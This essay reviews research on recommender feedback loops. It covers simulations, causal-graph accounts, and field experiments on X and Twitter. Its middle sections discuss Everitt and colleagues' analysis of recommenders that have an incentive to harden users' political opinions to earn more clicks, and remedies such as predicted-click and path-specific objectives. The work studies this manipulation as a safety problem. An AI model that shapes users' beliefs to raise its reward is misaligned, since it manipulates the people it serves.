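Chaney and colleagues' 2018 simulation supported the other complaint, that feedback loops make people alike. Krauth and colleagues illustrate the idea with two film fans, one who likes drama and horror and one who likes drama and science fiction. By chance, both get a drama first and rate it highly, so the system keeps recommending dramas to both and never learns that they differ. But in Krauth and colleagues' version of the 2018 simulation, users' recommendations overlapped less when the model was trained on its own recommendations than when it was trained on random data, and CAFL increased the overlap. In their MovieLens simulation, the loop did make recommendations more alike, and CAFL reduced the effect. They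 conclude that the type of model and the amount of data sometimes matter more than the loop.

Later simulations use real purchase histories. In *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025) simulated two years of shopping by 2,191 Amazon customers. They varied the adoption rate, the probability that a shopper picks from the recommended list instead of choosing alone. At higher adoption rates, each shopper spread their purchases more evenly over the products they bought, but with most recommenders the shoppers as a group concentrated on fewer products. Whether shoppers became more alike depended on the recommender. Going from no adoption to full adoption raised the average overlap between shoppers by 110% with LightGCN but cut it by as much as 33% with NeuMF. Both models occupy the same place in the same causal graph, so their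 opposite effects don't require a difference in causal structure.

The same team then revised half of its conclusion in *The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026), which used Amazon purchases by 1,021 people and Last.fm listening records of 366 people. The team ran eight recommenders separately on each dataset. They trained, tuned and tested each one on the first six months of real data, then ran the simulation for 24 months. Each simulated person chose as many items each day as the real person had, picking either from the system's top 20 or, when choosing alone, from a personal set of generally popular items (40%), their own past favourites (40%) and items new to them (20%). At the end of each month, the researchers retrained the recommender on the simulated choices. They tested adoption rates of 0, 20, 50, 80 and 100%, running each configuration five times.

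They measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when consumption is spread evenly over items and approaches 1 when a few items account for nearly all of it.

| Outcome | Amazon | Last.fm |
|---|---|---|
| Each person's concentration, as adoption rises | Small changes, mostly downwards at high adoption | Falls sharply |
| Concentration across everyone, as adoption rises | Generally rises, from 0.71 to 0.95 with the model SpectralCF | Changes little |
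| Overlap between people, as adoption rises | More than doubles with three of the eight models | Rises by 15% at most |
| Each person's concentration, over the 24 months | Rises at every adoption rate | Rises at every adoption rate |
| Overlap between people, over the 24 months | Rises markedly | Falls very slightly |

In the simulation, a higher adoption rate gives people a more varied start, but each person's consumption then becomes more concentrated month by month. Recommendations seem to broaden individual tastes in the 2025 study because it compared adoption rates at the end of the simulation instead of following the same people over time.

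Barlacchi and colleagues attribute this narrowing to the feedback loop. The recommender probably doesn't cause it, because they report the narrowing at every adoption rate, including zero, where nobody takes a recommendation. A more likely cause is the rule for how people choose without a recommendation, which keeps offering them their own past favourites. The measure also ignores items that a person never consumed, so someone who buys two products equally often scores as perfectly diverse, as does someone who buys two hundred equally often. The results for Amazon shoppers as a group are more convincing evidence of a recommender effect, because they vary strongly with adoption.

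Simulations like these support the fixed-graph view by showing that unchanging rules can produce large and lasting changes in behaviour. They can't show that the rules of real platforms are unchanging, because the researchers fixed the rules in advance. For example, the adoption rate stays where they set it for two years, while real users may come to rely on recommendations more heavily or less heavily over time. The 2025 study itself calls for checks against long-run observations or experiments.

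### Trying to learn the graph from logs

A more direct test would be to learn the causal graph from real logs at different times and check whether it changed. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2022) attempted the first step, learning a graph, in *Causal Structure Learning with Recommendation System*, using electronics data from Amazon and Walmart. Their graph connects product types and leaves out how the recommender works. For instance, an arrow from televisions to remote controls means that getting a television leads people to want a remote control.

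Xu and colleagues' account of the difficulty is probably more useful here than their method. A shopper who already wants a phone charger might see one among the recommendations and click on it. Another shopper who wants headphones might see the charger, change their mind and click on it too. In both cases the log contains a recommended charger followed by a click. Xu and colleagues concede that it may not be possible to tell from such data whether the recommendation changed the shopper's decision. An analyst with only these logs therefore can't measure the user-response mechanism.

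One model of shoppers' choices makes the simplifying assumption that the mechanism behind their own decisions stays the same whatever the recommender does. It attributes each choice either to that mechanism or to the recommender, and the recommender is the likelier explanation when nothing in the shopper's history would have led to the choice. If recommendations gradually changed how shoppers decide, the model would wrongly attribute the change to something else, because it includes only one, fixed decision mechanism. It therefore can't be used to check whether that mechanism changes.

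The method's accuracy is another concern. Xu and colleagues tested it in a simulation with 10,000 users, where they knew the true graph and could count the missing, extra and reversed arrows in the learned one. With 50 product types, their method made 52.6 errors on average, compared with 97.3 and 135.6 for two general-purpose methods. But they kept each possible arrow in the true graph with a probability of 0.01. If that figure is taken literally, the true graph had about 25 arrows at most, so a graph with no arrows would have had fewer errors than the one their method learned.

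### What a larger fixed graph costs

The methods that support the fixed-graph view assume a graph rather than discover one, and those graphs differ. In CAFL's graph, tastes affect ratings and nothing affects tastes. Xu, Ji and colleagues draw an arrow from a user's history to their current preferences, since someone who has watched many action films may be tired of them. Both graphs stay fixed through any amount of retraining, but only the second allows recommendations to change what people like.

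A defender of the view can reply that this argument is about which fixed graph is right. Any retrained system fits a larger fixed graph that includes the training process, the users' histories and every input that training might later use. The informed learner's dependency on the state likewise fitted a graph that included training.

This is true and useful in practice. Suppose engineers at the first cooking platform decide that 20 minutes is too much and reset θ to 10. In a graph without training, the problem looks solved. The larger graph predicts that the next two retrainings will raise θ to 15 and then 17.5. If the engineers instead limit how strongly predictions affect what people see, so that ε falls to 0.2, viewing settles at 12.5 minutes.

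However, this reply puts every possible arrow in the graph from the start, so no observation could count as a change in structure. This makes the view as uninteresting as the opposite view is under the loose reading.

It also gives up what made the smaller graphs useful, the missing arrows that rule out direct effects. CAFL can correct the ratings using only the system's own estimates because, in its graph, the past affects today's recommendations by only one route and recommendations don't affect tastes. Once tastes depend on history, an analyst has to compare people who have the same history but saw different items. With ten kinds of item and a memory of 20 items, there are 10²⁰ possible histories, so hardly any two people will match. The analyst then has to assume that similar histories have similar effects, and may not be able to confirm that from the logs.

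Fixed functions raise a similar problem. Suppose viewing follows 10 + 0.5θ while θ stays below 20, then an app redesign raises θ to 30 and viewing rises well above what the formula predicts. A defender of the view can say the function always had a bend at 20, while an opponent can say users now respond by a new rule. The data from before the redesign fit both accounts equally well.

To make the view testable, a defender has to name in advance some arrows that will stay absent. The obvious candidate is the arrow from the user-response mechanism to the policy. The formula described in X's May 2026 notes doesn't reward the system for changing what a user will want later, but this doesn't show that the arrow is absent, because the blind learner has no such reward either and its recommendations still depend on *h*.

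## The view that optimisation makes the system depend on how users change

The rival view is that there is an arrow from the user-response mechanism to the policy, so a recommender optimised for engagement chooses what to show partly because of how its choices change people. Much of the theory behind this view comes from Tom Everitt, a researcher at Google DeepMind, and his co-authors, who study the incentives that an objective creates for a system trained on it and often use recommenders as an example. They don't argue that months of retraining create the dependency. That claim is a reconstruction from their results, some of which count against it.

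### Incentives in a diagram

A causal influence diagram is a causal graph with three kinds of node. Decision nodes are the system's choices, utility nodes are the quantities its training rewards, and chance nodes are everything else. An arrow into a decision node shows what information the system has when it chooses. A decision node has no mechanism until somebody supplies a policy, so researchers can work out what the best policy would be like before anyone trains one. In *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019) proposed using these diagrams to identify which variables a system has an incentive to observe and which it has an incentive to control.

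*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey et al., 2021) applies the idea to a recommender that picks posts to get clicks. The system chooses posts based on a model of the user's original opinions. The posts influence the user's opinions, and the posts and the influenced opinions together determine the clicks. The worry is that a recommender might get more clicks by making users more emotional, for example because their clicks are then easier to predict.

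In an invented example of this analysis, a platform fills each session with either political or apolitical posts. Apolitical posts bring 10 clicks, whatever the user thinks. Political posts bring 8 clicks if the user's opinions stay the same and 16 if they harden while reading. Political posts harden a user's opinions with probability *q*, so they bring 8 + 8*q* clicks on average. When *q* is 0.5, they average 12 clicks, which is more than apolitical posts bring.

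Everitt and colleagues say there is an instrumental control incentive on a variable *X* if every optimal policy would have a different expected utility when *X* alone took the value it would have had under some other decision. Here the best policy gets 12 clicks. If users read the same political posts but kept the opinions that apolitical posts would have left them with, it would get 8. So there is an instrumental control incentive on opinions, and a third of the clicks come from the policy's effect on them.

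They prove that a diagram admits such an incentive on a variable exactly when the variable lies on a directed path from the decision to a utility node. Influenced opinions lie on such a path, from posts to opinions to clicks, but original opinions don't, because nothing the system shows can alter them. The best policy may still respond to original opinions, as any personalised feed does, and they call this a response incentive.

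A diagram "admits" an incentive if at least one set of mechanisms that fits the diagram produces it; not every set has to. For example, if *q* is 0.1, political posts bring only 8.8 clicks, so the best policy shows apolitical posts, whose clicks don't depend on opinions. There is then no incentive, even though the path is still in the diagram. The definition also excludes side effects. If posts harden opinions in a way that never affects clicks, there is no incentive, however large the effect on opinions.

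Whether the diagram admits an incentive to change users' opinions therefore depends on what counts as utility. The formula in X's May 2026 notes credits a post only with the reader's response to that post. Opinions that the reader forms afterwards are not on any path to that utility, so the diagram admits no incentive to change them. The company's engineers also optimise the system, but more slowly. Suppose they compare two versions of the feed by total engagement over a month and launch the winner. That total includes clicks from users whose opinions the winning version changed, so opinions are on a path to this utility, even if nobody at the company considers them.

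### Rewarding predicted clicks

Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding the recommender for predicted clicks instead of actual ones. A separately trained model of the user estimates how many clicks a set of posts would get, and the recommender's reward is that estimate, whatever the user then does. This removes the path in the diagram from posts through influenced opinions to utility. The recommender still has an incentive to increase predicted clicks, so it should keep delivering posts that suit the user.

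The remedy requires the model to predict what the original user would click on, without including the effect of posts the user has read since. One way to do this, they suggest, is to train the model to predict how many clicks each post would receive if the platform offered it individually.

Kenton and colleagues point out that engineers commonly fit click models to past users' data, which violates the condition. Some of those users' opinions hardened as they read, and the model learns the average over all of them. In the table, apolitical posts always score 10.

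| What the system earns | Score of political posts | Choice at *q* = 0.5 | Choice at *q* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual clicks | 8 + 8*q* | Political (12) | Apolitical (9.6) |
| Predicted clicks of the original user | 8 | Apolitical | Apolitical |
| Predictions from a model fitted to past users | 8 + 8*q* | Political (12) | Apolitical (9.6) |

The two systems rewarded for predicted clicks have the same influence diagram, with no path through influenced opinions, but only one of them does not respond to *q*. The other behaves just like the system rewarded for actual clicks. Kenton and colleagues conclude that researchers can trust incentives read off a diagram only if no mechanism other than a policy responds to another mechanism. The fitted click model fails this requirement because its predictions depend on *q*.

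### The retraining test

Their alternative is the mechanised causal graph, which adds a node for each mechanism. An arrow from one of these nodes to another means that changing the first mechanism changes the second.

In their simplest example, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares and can go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse slips the wrong way a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right nine times out of ten. The mouse finds it with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70 if it tries to go right, and 0.30 if it tries to go left. If the ice gets so bad that the mouse slips the wrong way three times out of four, the two probabilities swap, and a mouse with time to learn about the ice goes left. Its decision rule has changed because the mechanism behind its position changed, so the graph has an arrow from that mechanism to the decision rule.

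An experimenter can find all such arrows by changing one mechanism at a time, holding all but one of the others fixed, and checking whether that one changes. A further experiment removes the effect of the mouse's position on whether it gets the cheese. The mouse then stops adapting to the ice, which shows that its position mattered only as a way to get the cheese.

To test the recommender with the fitted click model, the experimenter changes *q*, collects new logs, refits the click model and retrains the policy. If the new policy differs from the old one, the policy depends on the user-response mechanism. In the graph, the user-response mechanism affects the mechanism behind predicted clicks, which affects the policy. If hardened readers clicked no more than anyone else, changing *q* would not change the policy, so opinions matter here only through their effect on clicks.

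The change in *q* has to last through retraining, since a frozen policy can't adapt to it. Kenton and colleagues define agents, roughly, as systems that would choose differently if their choices had different effects, so the training process counts as an agent but the frozen policy doesn't. They consider this an insight, since much of a simple agent's goal-directedness often comes from the process that creates it.

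Their proof that the procedure finds the right graph assumes that every agent responds optimally to every change and breaks ties the same way each time. Real training doesn't reliably do either. Two rounds of training on the same logs can produce somewhat different rankings, so an experimenter would also need to retrain with *q* unchanged, for comparison. Finding no difference is also only weak evidence that the policy doesn't depend on *q*. If *q* only falls from 0.5 to 0.3, for example, political posts still score 10.4 and the policy stays the same, even though it does depend on *q*.

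Kenton and colleagues also describe a recommender that passes this test as influencing the user in a goal-directed way. That seems too strong, because the blind learner from the two-item recommender also passes, even though its dependence on how users change can lose it clicks. At *h* = 0.22, it shows newcomers the provocative item, which brings 0.91 expected clicks over their first two visits, whereas the calm item would have brought 1.0. The test detects that a system's choices depend on how users change, but not whether the system gains from changing them.

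### Scoring only some of the effects

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) specify more exactly what the safe version of the remedy should compute. They call parts of the world delicate if they are hard to write a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate influence. A person's political beliefs might be delicate, since it is unclear who should decide which beliefs a feed ought to encourage. A path-specific objective credits the system only with effects that don't pass through the delicate variable.

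To score a choice, the designers set the delicate variable to the value it would have had under some default action and calculate everything else as usual. If the default is to show apolitical posts, political posts score 8 for a user with unhardened opinions, whatever *q* is, and the system shows apolitical ones. If the designers can simulate the whole system, they can work out how opinions would develop under a default policy they trust. Otherwise, they can assume a rule for how opinions drift, or hold opinions at their current value. Everitt and colleagues took the last approach when they proposed rewarding clicks predicted by a frozen model of the user's preferences.

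The resulting system still reacts to changes it had no incentive to cause. Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns a reward of 1, and the short way earns 10, but a person is standing on it. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short way. An agent with a path-specific objective goes the long way, but if the person has fallen in for some other reason, it takes the short way. Likewise, the recommender would show political posts to someone whose opinions had hardened elsewhere, because those posts bring 16 clicks from that user.

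This makes the user safe only if opinions are stable, that is, unlikely to go wrong when nothing is deliberately pushing them. Suppose political posts brought 11 clicks even from readers whose opinions didn't change. The path-specific objective would then favour those posts, which would go on hardening opinions at the rate *q* even though the incentive to change opinions was gone.

Farquhar and colleagues saw something similar in a test using a 2020 simulation by Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, with ten types of user and ten types of article. Users who clicked became more likely to return, and by assumption all users grew more interested in the topics they saw. A population of recommenders learned side by side for 2,000 steps, and every ten steps copies of the best replaced the worst. Farquhar's team changed the score used to pick the best, calculating clicks as if users' tastes had never changed,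 had developed under random recommendations, or had followed a simple rule.

Over 100 runs, all three versions slowed the drift in users' tastes without meaningfully reducing accuracy, but none stopped it. Even completely random recommendations caused some drift, and accurate ones caused more because they showed people the same topics more often. So part of the drift came from the incentive and part from recommending accurately to users whose interest in a topic grows with exposure. The size of each part on a real platform depends on how strongly exposure changes tastes, which the simulation assumed.

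Calculating a path-specific objective for real users is also difficult. Suppose political posts lead people to open the app more often. Opening it more often brings more clicks directly, which should count, and also hardens opinions further, which shouldn't. To separate the two effects, the designers need to know how someone would click if they opened the app more often but their opinions developed as if they hadn't, and no experiment can produce such a person. Farquhar and colleagues accept that experiments alone can't identify these effects beyond a single time step, and that designers need further assumptions, which are easier to justify in a simulation.

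Even for a single session, the designers need to know that readers whose opinions didn't change give 8 clicks, but their logs mix those readers with the rest. If they estimate the figure from the mixed logs, the score depends on *q* again.

### Whether a capable system must model its users

Other researchers have studied what a system must represent to perform well. If good performance required a causal model of users, enough optimisation would presumably have to produce one.

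*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that a system must have learned an approximate causal model of the variables that affect its utility if it keeps its regret low under a large enough set of changes to its environment. Regret is the gap between the expected utility of the system's policy and the best achievable. The model becomes exact as regret falls to zero. An Alignment Forum post titled *summary of robust agents learn causal world model* gives the intuition that a system can keep utility high through all sorts of disturbances only if it has learned how the direct causes of utility work, then how their causes work, and so on upstream.

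The proof recovers the model from the system's choices. Suppose that outside events, rather than posts, harden the opinions of a share *r* of users, and that an experimenter can set *r*. A system that always makes the better choice switches to political posts when their clicks, 8 + 8*r*, exceed the 10 that apolitical posts get, which happens at *r* = 0.25. From this switching point, the experimenter can infer that the shortfall in clicks for political posts among unhardened users, compared with apolitical posts, is a quarter of the clicks that hardening adds. Richens and Everitt show that, in almost all cases, enough switching points found by intervening on every variable determine all the arrows and probabilities upstream of the utility. If the system falls slightly short of optimal, the recovered model has small errors and may miss the weakest arrows.

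A recommender probably doesn't meet the theorem's conditions. It would have to perform well under interventions on every relevant variable, including moods and opinions that no platform records. It would also have to do this without retraining, because the theorem is about systems that are given information about what has changed and adapt using only what they have already learned. A company that retrains its recommender doesn't need it to adapt this way. When users start behaving differently, the next batch of logs reflects the change, and the retrained policy fits the new behaviour without a model of why it changed.

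The 2024 proof also leaves out tasks in which the system's decisions affect its utility by changing the environment, which are the tasks that matter for this view. Richens and Everitt expected that the proof could be extended, and Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, have since proved a version for systems whose actions affect their environment. This removes one obstacle to applying the theorem to recommenders, but the theorem still requires the system to be robust to distribution shifts.

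A second result from 2025 separates long-horizon systems from myopic ones. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, study agents that can pursue many different goals on request, each made up of as many as *n* sub-goals in sequence. Suppose an agent achieves every such goal with at least 1 − δ times the best possible probability. Then anyone who has its policy can work out the probability *P* that a given action leads from one state to another, with an error of at most

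√( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) )

If *P* is 0.2 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most 0.19 for goals of 11 steps and 0.06 for goals of 101 steps. So agents that succeed at longer goals must contain more accurate information about how their actions affect the world.

Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent is optimal only at goals it must reach on the next step, its policy places no useful limits on those probabilities. A recommender that is rewarded only for the next click is much closer to this kind of agent, so these results give no reason to think it must contain a model of how its users change.

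Neither half of the result fits recommenders exactly. The theory assumes that the agent sees the full state of its environment and that every state is reachable from every other, but platforms don't see opinions, and some users may never change back. When the agent doesn't see the full state, its policy can depend on how users change while containing hardly any information about it. For example, the blind learner doesn't receive the user's state, and its choice depends on *h*, but anyone who sees that choice can learn only whether *h* is above or below 0.2.

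### When training doesn't find the incentive

The main objection to this view is that an incentive in a diagram describes optimal policies, and a trained recommender may be far from optimal. A recommender can learn to change opinions to get more clicks only if its logs include cases where it showed people posts that change opinions, and the extra clicks came soon enough to count. Training then has to credit the right posts for those clicks. X shows 35 posts at a time, so if someone's opinions shift over twenty visits, up to 700 posts preceded the shift, and the logs don't show which ones caused it.

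The diagrams can't tell us how likely this is because, as Everitt and colleagues acknowledge, they don't show how strong an incentive is. An incentive worth a third of all clicks looks the same in a diagram as one worth a click in ten thousand, though the weaker one would probably be lost in the noise of training.

A defender of the view could reply that the system doesn't have to trace the clicks back to particular posts. If a company runs several versions of its recommender and keeps the one that gets the most engagement, it can select a version that happens to harden opinions based on total engagement alone. But a two-week test would still miss a change in users that takes two months to show up in their clicks.

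Sustained optimisation matters because it can make a system more likely to act on an incentive it already has. The influence diagram doesn't represent that process, so it is the same on the first day as after a thousand retrainings. Everitt and colleagues say that causal relationships that change over time are hard to express in such diagrams.

Suppose the click model is first fitted to too few sessions to detect the extra clicks from hardened readers, so it predicts 9 clicks for political posts at any *q*. Changing *q* and retraining would then not change the feed. After a year of logs, the model predicts 8 + 8*q*, and the same experiment switches the feed from political to apolitical posts. Two experimenters who ran this test a year apart would draw different graphs, although the company had changed neither the objective nor the kind of data it collected.

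## The view that the lasting changes are in users and creators

In that last example, the software learned something new while its users stayed the same. The recommender could also keep working as it always did while users come to follow different accounts and hold different opinions, and creators learn to post different things. No single author defends this whole view. Its parts come from economics, field experiments and media research, and they aren't equally well supported.

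### When behaviour misleads the platform

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, by Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, models a platform that aims only to make its users happy but has to infer what they want from what they do. The paper introduces the model with the example of a party guest who absent-mindedly empties a bowl of potato chips. The host concludes that the guest loves chips and refills the bowl, though the guest may have been hoping somebody would take it away. Refilling the bowl would probably have been right if it had held salad.

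In the model, each user has two selves. The impulsive one, system 1, goes on to the next item whenever the current one appeals to it. Otherwise the thoughtful one, system 2, decides whether to stay, and its preferences count as what the user really wants. Four quantities matter:

- *v* is the average value of an item to system 2 while it is still interested
- *W* is what the same time would be worth off the platform
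- *q* is the chance, after each item, that system 2 wants another
- *p* is the chance that an item hooks system 1, which Kleinberg and colleagues call its moreishness

System 2 wants to be there for 1/(1 − *q*) items on average and gains *v* − *W* from each. The user then stays for another *p*/(1 − *p*) items because system 1 keeps going, and each of those costs *W*. So on average

session length = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

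welfare = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

If welfare would be negative, system 2 foresees this and the user never opens the app. With *v* at 2 and *W* at 1, four kinds of content give these results:

| Content | *q* | *p* | Items per session | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.8 | 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| Interesting for longer | 0.875 | 0.5 | 9 | 7 |
| More moreish | 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
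| More moreish still | 0.8 | 0.85 | 0 | 0 |

In the second and third rows, the platform sees the same growth in sessions, from 6 items to 9, although one user is much better off and the other has lost three quarters of the benefit. If the platform keeps making its content more moreish, sessions approach 10 items as *p* approaches 5/6, beyond which the user quits. Kleinberg and colleagues compare this to going cold turkey.

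Cunningham (2023), in an essay on ranking by engagement, gives some reasons to doubt that platforms get this far. In experiments, users with engagement-ranked feeds are substantially more likely than those with chronological feeds to still be using the platform in the long run. He adds that platforms would choose retention over engagement if they had to, and that they often include measures of quality in the ranking because poor content drives people away. This is a good argument against the idea that people would generally prefer an unranked feed. But in the model, a user's continued return shows only that visits are still worth something to them, and the user in the third row also keeps returning.

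In this model, both of the user's selves keep the same tastes throughout. Only the content changes, as the platform moves to material that system 1 finds harder to leave. A rise in engagement is therefore poor evidence that users have changed, and it is also poor evidence about the software.

The mix of users who remain can change permanently. Suppose half the users have a *q* of 0.8 and the other half have a *q* of 0.9, which means they get enough from the platform to tolerate a *p* of up to about 0.91. When *p* rises from 0.5 to 0.85, the users with a *q* of 0.8 leave and the others stay. The average session grows from 8.5 items to nearly 16, but the users with the strongest complaint no longer produce any data.

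### How strong the links of the loop are

Researchers have to measure more than engagement to find out whether users change. In *From “Filter Bubbles”, “Echo Chambers”, and “Rabbit Holes” to “Feedback Loops”*, Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2023) divide the feedback loop into three links: what users engage with affects what the system shows them, what they see affects what they think, and what they think affects what they engage with. Engineers control only the first link, since the other two depend on psychology and on everything else in people's lives.

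The first link is the least surprising, since recommenders are designed to respond to behaviour. Automated accounts that watch one type of video on YouTube or TikTok tend to be shown more of it, although they can exaggerate the effect because they stick to one type more consistently than people do.

Evidence for the second link mostly shows small effects. Stray and colleagues report that non-personalised political advertising seems to have little influence on votes, and that watching more Fox News has a modest influence. Facebook raised turnout with a message pinned to the top of the feed, and in another experiment it changed the emotions users expressed by altering what they saw. In *The limited effects of social media use on misperceptions*, Garrett (2026) analysed two large panel studies that also tracked people's online activity, and found that use of Facebook, Twitter, YouTube or Instagram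 was not associated with a significant decline in Americans' ability to tell true claims from false ones. However, Garrett measured use of the platforms as a whole, so benefits from other parts of a site could have offset harm from ranking.

The third link also seems weak on average. People like reading things they agree with, but they avoid the other side much less than is often supposed. In one study that Stray and colleagues cite, visitors to sites with white supremacist content were twice as likely as Yahoo News visitors to read the *New York Times* site in the same month. Researchers can rarely test this link directly, because they would have to change people's beliefs on purpose.

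Stray and colleagues think all three links probably exist in some form. They found no study that connected the links in a closed loop among real users of a recommender, partly because researchers measure each link differently.

When each link in a feedback loop is weak, the loop as a whole is weaker still, because the effects of the links multiply. Suppose that one extra unit of engagement with political posts adds 0.5 units of them to the feed, each extra unit shown shifts opinion by 0.2 units, and each unit of opinion shift adds 0.5 units of engagement. One pass through the loop then adds 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.05 units of engagement, and repeating it indefinitely adds only about 5% to the original increase. This assumes that opinion depends only on the current feed. If shifts in opinion persist and accumulate, the total effect can be much larger. A small average effect can also hide a large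 effect on a few people.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

In an experiment reported in *Nature* in 2026, Gauthier and colleagues measured the second link on a live platform, X, and also recorded whom users followed. Of the 4,965 users in the main sample, 76% had the algorithmic feed, X's default, before the study, and 24% had chosen the chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned users to one of the two feeds regardless of their earlier setting and paid them to stay on it.

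Among people who started on the chronological feed, the researchers compared those who switched to the algorithmic feed with those who stayed. They made the same comparison among people who started on the algorithmic feed, some of whom switched to the chronological one. The table gives the effects in standard deviations, which measure how much people typically differ from the average.

| Outcome | Switching on | Switching off |
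|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Belief that investigating Trump is unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin attitudes on Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 |
| All these political attitudes combined | +0.12 | +0.02 |
| Following conservative activists | +0.18 | −0.01 |

All the effects of switching the algorithm on are statistically significant, and none of the effects of switching it off are. A shift of 0.12 would move someone from the 50th percentile of opinion to about the 55th. Among people who switched to the algorithm, 40.9% had a negative view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, compared with 33.4% of those who didn't. Neither switch affected which party people identified with or how much they disliked the other party.

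Switching the algorithm off did not undo the effects of switching it on. A full reversal would have been about −0.12 on the combined measure, and the estimate of +0.02 is precise enough to rule that out. But the researchers never switched the same person on and then off again. The people in the right-hand column were already using the algorithmic feed when the study began, while those in the left-hand column had deliberately avoided it. The design therefore does not fully support Nature Asia's summary that the effects "endure even after algorithmic curation is removed".

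Gauthier and colleagues suggest that follow lists are part of the explanation, because some users follow the conservative activists the algorithm shows them, and those accounts then keep appearing when the feed is chronological. To test this, the researchers compared the chronological feeds that participants saw or would have seen. Among people who started on the chronological feed, the share of posts by conservative accounts in that feed was 9 percentage points (60%) higher for those who switched to the algorithm than for those who stayed. Feeds from before the experiment showed no such difference. Switching the algorithm off didn't significantly change the share of conservative posts that people saw, though only 599 participants supplied feeds for that comparison.

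This is good evidence that exposure to the algorithm changes users' follow lists, but weaker evidence that those changes explain the asymmetry in opinions. Nobody randomised the follow lists, so the study can't separate the effect of new follows from the effect of seven weeks of algorithmic posts. The two groups may also differ in personality. Someone who wants control over their feed could both choose the chronological setting and react more strongly to losing it. The asymmetry remained when the researchers reweighted the groups to match on characteristics such as age and education, but they accept that unmeasured traits may contribute. In the paper they write that follow lists help explain the asymmetry, which is a safer claim than the one in the University of St.Gallen's announcement, that follow lists explain it.

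A follow list is a stored fact about the user, so changing it is a push to the system's state, like the bug in the two-item recommender. The chronological feed showed everyone the newest posts from the accounts they followed, so people saw different posts because their lists differed. Gauthier and colleagues didn't measure whether people now respond differently to the same post, which would be a change in the user-response mechanism. Their results support a lasting change in users, but the change is probably in stored facts such as follow lists rather than in how users respond to posts.

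The experiment also can't show that X's software stayed the same. The researchers acknowledge that a platform can change its algorithm during a study without telling anyone. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) raises this problem with an earlier experiment on Facebook, which ran during the 2020 US election and found no political effects from replacing the algorithmic feed with a chronological one. After the election, Facebook made temporary emergency changes to its feed to limit false claims of voter fraud, and the experiment's published conclusions didn't take them into account. Bagchi and colleagues were writing about exposure to misinformation, but their point applies to the political results too, because for part of the study the chronological feed may have been compared with an algorithm that limited misinformation more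 than usual.

### What attention does to creators

Creators who get a lot of likes also tend to post a lot, but this doesn't show that likes make people post. Good creators may both post more and get more likes. Mummalaneni, Yoganarasimhan and Pathak (2026), in *How Do Content Producers Respond to Engagement on Social Media Platforms?*, separated these explanations with an experiment on 4.9 million Twitter users in September 2021. They randomly chose a third of these users and, for about two weeks, multiplied the ranking score of each of their posts by 16. They used this method because they considered it unacceptable to fake likes. More people saw the posts, and more people liked, shared or replied to them. The creators could see the extra engagement but not the boost.

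Boosted users received 724 engagements on average, compared with 269 for the rest. The median was 8 in both groups, so most of the gain went to a minority. In the following two weeks, boosted users spent 6 minutes more on Twitter, a 1% increase on an average of 589 minutes.

Dividing those 6 minutes by the 456 extra engagements gives less than one second per engagement. People whose posts became very popular dominate that figure, and they may hardly notice one more like. Mummalaneni and colleagues therefore used a second method that estimates a separate response for each user from their earlier activity. It gives an average of 8.4 seconds per engagement, and more than 2.12 minutes for the most responsive 1%. Strong responders tended to have older accounts and more connections but to use the platform less regularly. Engagement also led people to post more and to like more of other people's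 posts, and the relative effect on posting was larger.

Ranking therefore affects what creators do by changing the engagement they receive, although most creators barely respond. The experiment didn't test whether ranking changes the type of thing they post, because the boost applied equally to everything a person posted and so gave nobody a reason to prefer outrage to holiday photographs. To test that, the experimenters would have had to boost only some kinds of post and then look at what the creators posted next. They also followed people for only two weeks after the boost ended.

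The result can't simply be scaled up either, as Mummalaneni and colleagues note. Only about 0.8% of active users got the boost. If Twitter had multiplied everyone's scores by 16, the order of posts would not have changed and nobody would have gained attention.

### From single creators to the whole supply

The larger claim is that ranking changes what there is to recommend. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that debates about whether feeds change beliefs overlook this effect. In his account, ranking rewards some messages, people who post learn which ones spread, and the supply of information available to everyone gradually changes. He thinks this is why there can be serious risks to the information ecosystem even though findings on persuasion are mixed.

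Clementson's November 2026 piece is a commentary. It opens with experiments on Meta's platforms and on X that measured how feeds affect the people who read them. These are good evidence for his statement that persuasion effects vary between platforms and moments, but they didn't measure the supply of content. The Twitter boost provides some of that missing evidence, because it shows that extra attention makes some people post more. It is still an inference that creators learn which messages do well, and that enough of them have learned it to change the overall supply. Both inferences seem plausible, given how closely many creators watch their numbers.

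Other writers put even more weight on creators. In *Do We Need a Distributive Politics of Attention?*, Törnberg (2026) argues that media change politics less through what citizens think than through the competition among politicians, journalists and movements to be heard. Munger, a political scientist, considers audience feedback on producers by far the largest effect of social media, although he bases this on his own model of supply and demand.

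Clementson is right that the persuasion experiments do not rule out a supply effect. In the X study, both groups read posts from the same creators. If years of engagement ranking had made all of those creators angrier, both feeds would have become angrier and comparing them would not reveal the change, so even a result of zero would be compatible with a large change in supply.

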